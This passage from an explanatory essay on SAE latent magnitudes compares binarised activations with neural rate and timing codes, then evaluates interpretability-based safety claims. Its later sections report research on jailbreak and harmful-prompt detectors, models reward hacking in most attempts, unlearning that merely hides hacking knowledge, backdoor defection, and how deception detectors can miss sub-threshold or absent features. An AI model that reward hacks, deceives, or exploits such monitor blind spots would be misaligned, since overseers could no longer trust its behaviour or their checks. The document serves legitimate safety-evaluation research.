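The width of a plateau depends on how much change the researcher counts as a response. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), for example, counted the steps until the activations at layer 11 had moved by a distance of 20, and a shorter distance would have produced narrower plateaus. A smooth curve can also look flat near its lowest point. If loss rises with the square of the strength, a tenth of the strength raises loss by only a hundredth as much. To establish a real plateau, researchers would have to show that the response stays below what such a curve predicts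 and then rises abruptly.

A feature's "on" values may differ in their effects even if there is a plateau around one of them. The model might ignore a change in the bridge latent from 6.0 to 5.8 but respond to one from 6.0 to 3.0. Rotation experiments can't settle this, because they change the direction of the whole vector while holding its length fixed. The in-range experiment would have to cover the full range from weak to strong activations.

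### Suppressing some values more than others

To remove a concept from a model, researchers often set the relevant units to zero whenever they are active. This treats every active value as equally related to the concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead suppresses a unit only when its activation falls within the range typical of the concept. In one test with four classes of text, this reduced accuracy on the target class by 79–96 percentage points and on the other classes by 13–28 points.

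Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, make the suppression depend on the exact value. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates how likely it is that an activation x came from a text about the target concept c:

π(x) = f(x | c) / (f(x | c₁) + f(x | c₂) + … + f(x | c_k))

Here f(x | c) is how common the value x is in texts about c, and the sum is over all k concepts in the dataset. The method then replaces x with (1 − π(x))x if x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's average for the target concept, and leaves other values unchanged.

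Suppose a unit averages 60 on sports articles and 90 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. To remove sports, APP would change the unit's activations like this:

| Original activation | Probability that the text is about sports | Activation after APP |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99% | 0.7 |
| 75 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 80 | 18% | 65.4 |
| 90 | 1% | 90 (outside the range) |

An on/off reading would record the unit as "on" in all four cases, and full masking would set all four values to zero.

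Fereidouni and colleagues compared several methods on Gemma 2 2B and on SAEs trained on it. The table shows results for news topics, using an SAE with about 65,000 latents. The second column shows how much more accuracy fell on the target topic than on the others, and the third shows the same difference for the model's confidence. AURA reduces each unit by a fixed proportion, whatever its activation.

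| Method | Extra loss of accuracy | Extra loss of confidence | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.230 |
| AURA | 0.577 | 0.367 | 0.592 |
| Typical range only | 0.587 | 0.125 | 0.542 |
| Full masking | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.763 |

Here full masking matched APP on accuracy but raised perplexity about twenty times as much. Elsewhere it usually also removed concepts less selectively, and it ranked last in 36 of 40 comparisons on SAEs. APP had the smallest increase in perplexity in all 25 settings.

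The comparison with AURA makes it less clear how much the exact values contributed. AURA doesn't use these values to set how much it suppresses a unit, yet it had the best accuracy more often than APP. APP's main advantage was that it did less damage, perhaps partly because it removed less activation overall. Comparing the methods with the same total activation removed would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right values.

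APP can also leave a concept's strongest activations unchanged. In the sports example, it would not alter an activation of 86 or more, even on an article entirely about sport. If the model depends most on a unit's strongest activations, as Tigges and colleagues found for neurons, APP could leave in place much of the influence it is meant to remove.

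## Spikes, firing rates and timing in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long faced a similar question about biological neurons, which communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. At any moment a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, but a series of identical spikes can carry a graded quantity in several ways. Neuroscientists still disagree about which of these ways the brain uses.

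### Stronger stimuli, more spikes

A spike is all-or-none, meaning that once a stimulus is strong enough to trigger one, strengthening it further doesn't make the spike bigger. Edgar Adrian's Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932), describes early evidence of this from muscle. The physiologist Keith Lucas stimulated a band of muscle containing only a few fibres and found that the contraction grew in sudden steps. There were never more steps than fibres, as one would expect if each fibre contracted either fully or not at all.

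In 1926 Adrian and Yngve Zotterman reported recording the impulses in a single nerve fibre. They cut away a frog's muscle until only one sense organ was left, then stretched it. As the stretch increased, the impulses stayed the same size but their frequency rose from about 10 a second to 50 or more. Adrian concluded that the impulses could signal "far more than the mere fact that excitation has occurred". *Mechanotransduction in the muscle spindle* (Bewick and Banks, 2014) describes this frequency code as the way almost all neurons communicate over long distances.

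The frequency depended on how quickly the muscle was stretching as well as how far it was stretched. A stronger stimulus can also activate more fibres. As blood pressure rises, each fibre from the pressure sensor in the carotid artery fires faster, and more fibres start firing. Recording only which fibres were active would therefore keep some information about the pressure, as with sets of thresholded latents.

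In *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* (2022), researchers electrically stimulated single touch fibres. In eight fibres, raising the pulse rate steadily increased the pressure that people felt. The researchers tested five of these further and found no increase above 150 pulses a second. The size of the signal, here the pulse rate, therefore affected sensation over only part of its range. However, more frequent pulses are also closer together, so this experiment can't separate the effect of rate from that of timing.

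### Propositions and confidence

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) uses the all-or-none law to describe neurons in the language of logic. It divides time into steps, each as long as the delay between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's response. In the model, a neuron fires if enough excitatory inputs fired on the previous step and no inhibitory input did. "Neuron 1 fires at time t", written N₁(t), is a proposition that is either true or false.

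One of their examples is an illusion in which a brief touch from a cold object feels hot, while a longer touch feels cold. If N₁ and N₂ are the heat and cold receptors, and N₃ and N₄ produce the sensations of heat and cold, then

N₃(t) = N₁(t − 1) or [N₂(t − 3) and not N₂(t − 2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t − 2) and N₂(t − 1)

Cold that lasts two steps satisfies the second equation, so it feels cold. Cold that lasts one step can't satisfy that equation but does satisfy the bracketed part of the first, so it feels hot. The network distinguishes the two durations by combining yes-or-no facts about different times.

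In McCulloch and Pitts's description, each proposition concerns one possible spike at one moment. Forty spikes in a second make forty propositions true, so the description preserves the firing rate, which would be lost if we recorded only that the neuron was "on" during that second. McCulloch and Pitts also warned that their formal equivalence was not a factual explanation, since they thought some changes in a neuron's responsiveness depended on continuous changes in its threshold.

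In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that a high firing rate means high certainty that the feature a neuron responds to is present. On this view, 10 and 50 spikes a second could be weak and strong evidence for the same thing, whereas in Adrian's experiment they reflected weak and strong stimulation. Similarly, a higher activation in a language model could mean either that a feature is present to a greater degree or that there is greater certainty that it is present.

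Confidence might also depend on how much a neuron's responses vary, rather than on their average rate. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) propose in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* that patterns of activity are samples from a probability distribution over what might be present, so more variable responses indicate more uncertainty. If a neuron represents the contrast of an edge, responses of 19, 20 and 21 would indicate more confidence than responses of 5, 20 and 35, although both sets average 20.

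### Why cortical neurons fire irregularly

Neurons in the cortex fire at irregular intervals, even when the stimulus is constant. If this irregularity is noise, only the average firing rate is informative, but if it reflects precisely when inputs arrive, the timing of individual spikes could carry information too.

Softky and Koch (1993), in *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration*, measured how irregularly about 250 neurons fired in two visual areas of awake macaques. They divided the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes by the average interval. This ratio is 0 for a neuron that fires perfectly regularly and 1 for one that fires completely at random. They first sorted the intervals by firing rate so that changes in rate wouldn't inflate the ratio, and found values between 0.5 and 1.

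These values are surprisingly high if a neuron adds up many small inputs before firing. If it fired after every n random inputs, the ratio would be 1/√n. In *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) compare this to a Geiger counter that clicks only after 40 radioactive decays. Its ratio would be about 0.16, so its clicks would be quite regular even though the decays are random. Softky and Koch's detailed simulation of a neuron matched the recordings only when they gave the neuron strong currents that made it respond to inputs arriving within about a millisecond of each other.

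Shadlen and Newsome proposed instead that inhibition roughly balances excitation, so a neuron's voltage wanders and reaches the threshold at irregular times. Their simulated neuron, with 300 excitatory and 150 inhibitory inputs, fired irregularly even though it added up its inputs over time. A neuron that detected coincidences also fired irregularly, but only if the effect of each input faded in under a millisecond, whereas measurements of real neurons gave 8–20 milliseconds. They concluded that the timing of spikes conveys "little, if any, information". In a later reply to Softky, Shadlen and Newsome (1995) compared the exact pattern of spikes to tea leaves in a cup, from which one can infer only whether the tea is stronger or weaker.

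Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, report recordings from one neuron while a monkey saw exactly the same moving dots 210 times. The firing rate rose and fell at similar times on each repeat, but the individual spikes did not recur at the same times. The variance of the spike count was about 1.3 times its average. At that ratio, a neuron that averages 50 spikes in a second has a standard deviation of about 8 spikes, so one second of its activity can't reliably distinguish a rate of 45 from one of 50.

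They suggest that the cortex solves this by representing each quantity with 50–100 neurons. In 10 milliseconds, a neuron with a rate of 100 spikes a second fires about once, so its signal is close to on or off. A hundred such neurons together fire about 100 spikes in that time. If they fire independently and at random, the total typically varies by only about 10%, so the group can carry a graded quantity within 10 milliseconds.

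*Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons* (1998) complicates this account. Researchers injected artificial synaptic currents into neurons in brain slices and found that the currents had to imitate synchronous inputs, rather than independent ones, to explain the irregular firing seen in waking animals. This suggests that the timing of inputs matters, although the synchrony might still be shared noise rather than information.

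The threshold for firing also exaggerates small differences. In *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, Carandini (2004) found that a neuron's voltage varied little when a stimulus was repeated, even though its firing varied a lot. Reading a latent as on or off can have a similar effect. With a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the latent from off to on, while a change from 0.51 to 6.0 leaves it on.

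### Precise spikes in slices and in the retina

Neurons can fire irregularly and still be reliable. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the first spike was precisely timed, but the timing of the last spike in the 0.9-second pulse had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. When the current fluctuated as real inputs do, the neurons could repeat their spikes to within a millisecond.

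The mechanism that generates spikes therefore adds little noise. However, Mainen and Sejnowski bypassed the synapses, which may be less reliable, and they note that precise timing may have no physiological significance. The number of spikes was also highly reproducible, so the experiment doesn't favour timing over rate as the carrier of information.

In *Rapid Neural Coding in the Retina with Relative Spike Latencies*, Gollisch and Meister (2008) compared the information in spike timing with the information in spike counts. They recorded from ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain, in an isolated salamander retina. They flashed a striped pattern in one of eight positions and measured how well a cell's response identified the position. Perfect identification would provide 3 bits. The delay before a cell's first spike provided up to 2 bits, and for most cells the spike count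 provided considerably less information than the delay.

Most cells fired for most or all of the eight positions. If a cell fires for all eight, an on/off record of its response can't show which one appeared. In some cells the number of spikes hardly changed either, but the delay before firing varied by as much as 40 milliseconds across positions, with a standard deviation of only 3–5 milliseconds when the same pattern was repeated. A single all-or-none spike thus conveyed a graded quantity through its timing.

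A cell's delay is useful only to a receiver that knows when the image appeared. Gollisch and Meister avoided this problem by comparing the delays of two cells, and for some pairs the difference provided more than 2 bits of information. Lower contrast delayed both cells by similar amounts, so the difference hardly changed. In *Computing Complex Visual Features with Retinal Spike Times* (2013), Gütig, Gollisch and colleagues later explored how other neurons could use these delays to compute complex features of an image. An experimenter's ability to learn from the delays doesn't show that a salamander's brain uses them this way.

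### What the next neuron responds to

Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, argues that the dispute has focused too much on what an observer can learn, and that the important question is whether rates or individual spikes have a causal role in what the brain does next. Oxygen levels in the visual cortex also vary with the orientation of a bar that an animal sees, but this doesn't make oxygen the basis of the brain's computations.

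A firing rate is an average that researchers calculate from spikes, while the next neuron receives the spikes themselves. Let S be the process that turns a neuron's input spikes into its output spikes, and R the calculation that turns spikes into rates. According to the rate-based view, there is some function f for which

R(S(input spikes)) = f(R(input spikes))

Many different spike trains have the same firing rate, so describing a neuron's input by rate alone works only if all those trains lead to the same output rate. Treating a feature as on or off makes the same kind of assumption, that all its "on" values are interchangeable.

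Brette describes a test, similar to the interchange test, of the claim that firing rates alone determine how a neuron responds. The experimenter combines spikes from several input neurons, taken from different trials, which keeps each neuron's usual rate but removes the coordination between neurons. If the receiving neuron now responds differently, the claim is false.

A network's estimate can depend on coordination between neurons that their individual firing rates don't show. In the networks described in *Predictive Coding of Dynamical Variables in Balanced Spiking Networks* (Boerlin, Machens and Denève, 2013), neurons represent continuous quantities, and each neuron fires only if its spike improves the network's estimate. Suppose the estimate is accurate only if exactly one of two identical neurons fires. Each fires on half of the trials and looks random, but together they always produce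 one spike. If a researcher combines the first neuron's response on one trial with the second's on another, the total will be zero on a quarter of these pairings and two on another quarter. Each neuron's firing rate is unchanged, but the estimate is wrong half the time.

Brette's conclusion that the rate-based view has "virtually no empirical or theoretical support" seems too strong. Adrian explained that each impulse affects a muscle fibre for long enough that the effects of successive impulses add up, so the force of a contraction depends on their frequency. Shadlen and Newsome also describe a plausible way for cortical neurons to respond mainly to rates. But Brette is right that irregular firing doesn't establish the rate-based view, since much of a neuron's apparent noise can be predicted from the activity of its neighbours. The relative importance of rates and individual spikes may also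 differ between parts of the nervous system. *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* (2023), a study of turtle cortex, supports a larger role for individual spikes.

### Graded signals without spikes

Some neurons signal over short distances without spikes. Most bipolar cells, which connect the eye's light receptors to the ganglion cells, change their voltage continuously and release more or less of a chemical transmitter as it changes. Gollisch and Meister describe these cells' response to light as essentially linear.

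In Gollisch and Meister's model of the retina, the connection from a bipolar cell to a ganglion cell works like a ReLU. Some bipolar cells respond to increases in light and others to decreases, much as an antipodal pair of latents splits a signed quantity into its positive and negative parts. The ganglion cell adds these signals and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. With only that threshold left to adjust, the model predicted the delay of the first spike very well.

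A graded voltage therefore leads to an all-or-none spike, whose timing preserves much of the voltage's information about the pattern. Conversely, a graded activation in the bracket circuit leads to a choice between one bracket and two. Whether a signal is graded or all-or-none therefore doesn't determine whether the thing it represents is graded.

### Turning activations into spikes

People usually compare a ReLU unit's activation to a firing rate, not to a spike. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* gives some support for this, noting that units whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly approximate how cortical neurons' firing rates depend on their input current. If the comparison is right, treating an activation as only on or off discards the size of the response, which a rate code preserves. It is like recording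 that the frog's nerve fibre was active without saying whether it fired 10 or 50 times a second.

Researchers can convert a trained artificial network into a spiking one. In a simple version, each unit becomes a neuron that runs for T time steps and adds its input to a running total at each step. When the total reaches 1, the neuron fires and subtracts 1 from the total. Its firing rate, the number of spikes divided by T, replaces the original activation, which the researchers have scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

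If the total starts at 0.5 and the input is a constant a, the number of spikes in T steps is aT rounded to the nearest whole number. An activation of 0.3 produces three spikes in ten steps, which represents it exactly. In four steps it produces one spike, which represents 0.25, and in one step it produces none. The count can be any whole number from 0 to T, so there are T + 1 levels. With T = 1 the activation becomes 0 or 1, which is binarisation with a threshold of 0.5.

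For activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of the variance that survives is 1 − 1/T².

| Time steps (T) | Levels | Largest error | Variance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.125 | 94% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.063 | 98% |

The 0% is partly due to the choice of output values. Replacing 0 and 1 with 0.25 and 0.75 would preserve 75% even with one step. Still, a few extra levels recover most of what is lost, as they did in the binary autoencoder. These percentages reflect only rounding error in a single unit, so they don't show how much accuracy a whole network would lose.

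Real activations are rarely spread evenly, so preserving small values takes many time steps. If the bridge latent's highest recorded activation is 6.0 and the researchers scale that to 1, an activation of 0.3 becomes 0.05 and produces no spikes in a run of fewer than ten steps. If an unusual text later pushes the latent to 9.0, the spiking neuron can't represent the increase, because it already fires at every step when the activation is 6.0.

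Timing can also cause errors in a converted network that is meant to use only rates. Suppose a neuron receives an input of +1 on one step and −1 on the next. It fires on the first step, and the second input can't cancel that spike, although the inputs add up to zero. If the −1 arrives first, the neuron doesn't fire. A ReLU would receive the sum and output zero in both cases.

*Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks for Perception, Learning, Cognition* (2025), a review, claims that all rate-based brain models whose cells obey the standard equations for a neuron's membrane can be converted to spiking models with no loss of explanatory power. Even if this is true, it would show that many spikes can replace a firing rate, not that a single on-or-off value can.

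### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model's unit has one activation per token, and the next layer receives that number all at once. Tokens come in order, but there are no spikes within a token whose timing could carry information, so the retina's delays have no direct counterpart. This also means that an on/off reading loses more information about a model than about a neuron. Counting the spikes in a millisecond-by-millisecond record of whether a neuron fired still gives its firing rate. A latent's on/off record has only one entry per token, so the only other evidence of how strongly it was active on that token is which other latents were on.

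Activations are also far less noisy than the firing rates of cortical neurons. A model given the same text produces almost exactly the same activations each time, so its later layers could in principle use a difference as small as that between 5.8 and 6.0.

Firing rates can't be negative, and in the cortex they rarely exceed about 200 spikes a second. Neurons in many recent language models can have negative activations, and those that Tigges and colleagues studied reached no such ceiling on ordinary text.

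SAE latents are further removed from biological neurons, because they aren't units of the language model. Researchers calculate a latent's activation from the model's activations, much as they calculate a firing rate from spikes, so Brette's question applies to latents too. The oxygen level in the visual cortex is informative to an observer, but the next neuron doesn't respond to it. Similarly, a latent's activation might vary smoothly with some property of the text even if later layers don't respond to that activation.

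## Which safety claims hold when magnitude is ignored

Safety researchers use features to support several kinds of claim, and some depend on magnitude much more than others. Here are five common ones, starting with the least demanding:

1. This input contains X.
2. Removing the feature removes the behaviour.
3. One model or input shows more X than another.
4. The feature is absent, so the model isn't doing X.
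5. This circuit fully explains the behaviour.

X could be, for example, a request for malware or an attempt to deceive the user. The first claim holds if the threshold is well placed, but the last holds only if the on/off description is right about every part of the circuit.

### This input contains X

An on/off reading can support the claim that a feature detects X if the feature fires on most inputs that contain X and on few that don't. The claim can still be false if the feature responds to something that often accompanies X instead of X itself. Researchers can test this by running the detector on labelled inputs, including some unlike those they used to build it, and counting both misses and false alarms.

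The best evidence that on/off readings can be enough comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tried to detect harmful prompts, toxic text in five languages, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They ran existing SAEs on three versions of Gemma 2 and added up each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text. They set each total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, then trained a logistic regression on the results. These classifiers did better than ones based on word counts or on the model's activations at the last token. Keeping the magnitudes of the strongest latents on each token sometimes did better still, but usually only slightly.

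Magnitude still affected these classifiers. A latent that fires at 0.3 on one token becomes 0, but one that fires at 0.3 on each of four tokens totals 1.2 and becomes 1, so a long text can switch on a latent that a short text with equally weak activations would not. The logistic regression also combines up to 131,000 on/off values into a graded score, so a very toxic text could score higher by switching on more latents. The result supports treating a large set of latents as on or off, but the sparse-probing results for binary transcoders are better evidence about small sets.

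Google DeepMind had less success with SAEs, though binarisation wasn't the reason. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and jailbreaks, and also tested them on other datasets with different jailbreaks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

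A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents were enough for familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The latent-based detectors all used magnitudes, so the information must have been lost earlier or been hard to recover from a few latents. Some of it was missing from the SAE's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

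The two studies used different baselines, which may explain part of their disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues compared an SAE classifier that used the whole text with an activation probe that used only the last token. Some of the SAE's advantage may have come from having more of the text. In Google DeepMind's task, one well-chosen token worked about as well as the whole prompt. Anthropic, which tested SAE features in classifiers for bioweapon-related text, also describes raw activations as a strong baseline.

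Even an accurate label can name the wrong concept for a safety claim. Some of Google DeepMind's harmless prompts asked the model to count the words in a harmful request or repeat it in capitals. If the request is about making a bomb, a bomb-making latent should be on if its label means "text about bombs", but that would be a false alarm if the label means "the user wants to build a bomb". Raising the threshold may not help, because the text about bombs could activate the latent strongly whether or not the user wants to build one.

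Researchers can also build detectors without labelled examples. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This ranking doesn't show how much the size of the activations contributed. One way to find out would be to score the same texts twice with the same neurons, once using their activations and once using ones and zeros.

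Some detectors combine several on/off readings. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that detects elements such as "create content" and "personal information" and combines them in logical rules for threats such as phishing. Each rule needs a yes or no for each element. Suppose a rule requires two elements, and each detector catches 90% of cases and has a 5% false alarm rate. If the errors are independent, the rule catches 81% of inputs that contain both elements. It also fires on 4.5% of inputs that contain only one of them and 0.25% of inputs that contain neither.

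### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is harmful, and a latent detects harm imperfectly. Counting any activation as "on" catches 95% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A higher threshold catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%. For a million inputs, the results are:

| | Any activation | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs caught | 950 | 700 |
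| Harmful inputs missed | 50 | 300 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2% | 41% |

The higher threshold misses 250 more harmful inputs but avoids almost 49,000 false alarms. About 0.5% of the inputs between the two thresholds are harmful.

The better threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag blocks a request, the lower threshold blocks one in 20 harmless requests, which most companies would find unacceptable. If a flag only triggers a second check, the lower threshold may be better. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the harmful inputs it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the latent's. Together, the lower threshold and the second check would catch 855 harmful inputs with about 500 false alarms, so 63% of the final flags would be right. That is better than the higher threshold alone on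 both measures.

Anyone who had stored the activations could compare these options afterwards. A record of only whether the latent was active at all would let them add a second check but not raise the threshold. If they had recorded only whether the activation passed the higher threshold, they couldn't recover the 250 harmful inputs with weaker activations. Recording three levels (off, weak and strong) would keep both options open.

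The share of flags that are right also depends on how common the harm is. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found that three open models reward hacked in 50–96% of attempts across three benchmarks, meaning they got credit for a task through a shortcut instead of doing what was asked. If half of all inputs were harmful, 95% of the flags from the lower threshold would be right, instead of 2%.

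AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful inputs are, so a detector with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when harm is rare. At an AUROC of 0.999, on average 0.1% of harmless inputs score higher than a harmful one. If 1,000 of a million inputs are harmful, that is 999 harmless inputs, about as many as the harmful ones.

### Detecting something without explaining it

Even if reading a feature as on or off misrepresents what the model computes, a simple detector that relies on such a reading can be sound for safety use if its error rate has been measured, because it doesn't need to explain the computation. For example, Smith and colleagues don't know whether the model represents harmful intent as one concept or their linear probe combines many, but that uncertainty doesn't change how often the probe was right on their test prompts.

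Goodfire's work on reward hacking is a similar case. The researchers found a direction associated with cheating by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, without needing a full account of how the model comes to cheat. Their probes generalised well beyond the training data and caught reward hacking that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed.

This reply seems right, but a measured error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. In an early version of Google DeepMind's dataset, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while some harmless ones were questions. A detector based on this latent would have done well in the test but missed harmful questions in real use. The team noticed the problem by examining which latents separated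 the two sets, so knowing what a detector responds to can help researchers choose better tests.

Magnitudes can also change with the kind of input, which makes a fixed threshold less reliable. For example, the bracket circuit's reading fell below its threshold when lists grew longer. Researchers should therefore measure the detector's error rates separately for each condition in which they expect to use it, such as long texts or new jailbreaks.

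### Removing the feature removes the behaviour

An on/off reading can support the claim that a behaviour depends on a feature if researchers set the feature to zero wherever it is on and the behaviour stops. They don't need to know what different magnitudes represent. They do need to remove the feature completely, because partial suppression can leave its strongest activations in place. They also need to check that the model still works normally on other tasks, since a badly damaged model might stop doing almost anything.

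A feature may contribute to a behaviour even if the behaviour continues after the feature is removed. Suppose three neurons each add 3 to a model's tendency to refuse, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 5. Removing any one of them reduces the total from 9 to 6, so the model still refuses. Someone who recorded only whether the model refused would conclude that none of the neurons mattered. Measuring the log-odds of refusal could reveal that each removal weakened the tendency.

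Other neurons may also become more active when one is removed. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, describes this as self-repair and warns that looking for safety neurons in a single pass misses some of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Removing neurons in groups is a better test than removing them one at a time.

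A behaviour can also disappear while the ability behind it remains. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, describes two ways of testing these models with 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When asked to choose A, B, C or D, some models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. On most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first.

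Scores on the first test were low because it recorded only the letter the model chose. The probabilities contained graded information about the knowledge that remained in the model. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the correct answers back into first place. For two unlearning methods, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

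Trying to bring a behaviour back is therefore a good test of whether it has been removed. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have deleted. They then tested the models on other supposedly deleted facts that couldn't be worked out from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

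A direction that detects a behaviour well may be useless for removing it. Anthropic used linear features to detect "defection" by models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from the same questions Anthropic had used. This worked no better than steering along random directions. Directions built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

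### One model or input shows more X than another

A claim that one model shows "more X" than another can mean that X occurs more often or that it is stronger when it occurs. An on/off record can support only the first meaning. Suppose a deception latent is on for 10% of model A's tokens and 8% of model B's. When it is on, its average activation is 1 in model A and 4 in model B. The latent is on more often in model A, but its average activation over all tokens is higher in model B (0.32 versus 0.10).

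Keeping the magnitudes doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Two models have different activation spaces, so a reading of 3 might correspond to mild deception in one and serious deception in the other. Prompt length can also affect the reading within one model, as it did with persona vectors. Researchers can test the comparison on inputs that people have rated for the trait being compared. The readings should rise with the ratings in both models, and equal readings from the two models should correspond to about equal ratings. If they don't, researchers need to adjust the scales before comparing the models.

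Comparing a model with a later version of itself is easier because each neuron has a direct counterpart. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after fine-tuning, and found that neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

An on/off record would miss some of the changes in the unlearned models. According to 新智元, four of the unlearning algorithms greatly strengthened a group of neurons that had already been active on all text. Their activations became 3 to 50 times as large, and with one of the algorithms, TAR, they could become several hundred times as large. These models seem to work out the right answer in earlier layers and then suppress it close to the output. An on/off comparison would record the strengthened neurons as "on" both before and after unlearning, so an auditor relying on it would conclude that they hadn't changed.

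### The feature is absent, so the model isn't doing X

When a model's deception feature is off, deception is at best less likely, so we can't make the more useful claim that the model isn't deceiving anyone. In the threshold example, one input in 1,000 is harmful overall. That falls to about one in 19,000 among inputs on which the latent is completely off, and to about one in 3,300 among inputs below the higher threshold.

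If half of all inputs were harmful, 5% of those with the latent completely off would be harmful, compared with 23% of those below the higher threshold. The lower threshold is better for ruling out harm, but the higher one is better if every flag blocks a request, so one stored on/off value can't serve both purposes well.

These calculations also assume that researchers know how often the detector misses harm. It may miss more than they expect because weak activity can matter even below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a latent's pre-activation is 0.4 on each of 100 tokens. The latent is off throughout, but an attention head that averaged the underlying feature evenly over the text would receive 0.4. If the feature were instead 6.0 on one token and zero on the rest, the latent would be on once, but the average would be only 0.06.

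This may be uncommon, given what Tigges and colleagues found about weak neuron activations, but a safety claim may concern very unusual inputs. Researchers could test for the problem by removing below-threshold activity from the residual stream and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

The SAE may also have no latent for X. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This figure can't be applied directly to language models, whose true features are unknown, but it shows that an SAE can miss most of the true features.

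*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) points out that an SAE might capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the model's loss by only a small fraction of a nat. The missing features could easily include one for some rare and dangerous behaviour, even when average performance is good.

Researchers can look for such gaps by training a linear probe for X on the model's original activations. If the probe detects X on inputs where every relevant latent is off, the latents have missed it. Smith and colleagues suggest that missing directions may be one reason their SAE detectors did worse than a linear probe. However, training a probe requires examples of X, and researchers may have none if X is a behaviour they have never seen.

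X may also be spread over several latents, each too weak to count as on. Suppose four latents each have a threshold of 0.5, and X gives each a pre-activation of 0.4. All four are off, although their pre-activations total 1.6. Feature absorption can also switch off a general latent in the strongest cases of X. A single inactive neuron probably can't rule out a complicated behaviour either, because even the smallest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested needed thousands of neurons on each token. Measuring the combined activity of a group of latents or neurons is a better test than checking each one separately.

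A more defensible claim is that a detector was off and that it misses at most a certain share of cases. A test would need about 300 independent examples of X, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1%. The examples should include weak and disguised cases. For behaviours such as deliberate deception, researchers may have to construct most of the examples, and the detector could miss a larger share of real cases.

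### This circuit fully explains the behaviour

An on/off description can support this claim only if swapping any component's "on" value for another of its "on" values leaves the behaviour unchanged, as in the interchange test. Small errors in individual components can add up to a large error in the whole circuit. Suppose a circuit has 50 components, and replacing any one component's magnitudes with a fixed "on" value preserves the model's answer on 99% of inputs. If the errors are independent and never cancel, replacing all 50 would preserve the answer on about 61% of inputs. Later components may correct some of the errors, so researchers have to test the whole circuit as well as each part.

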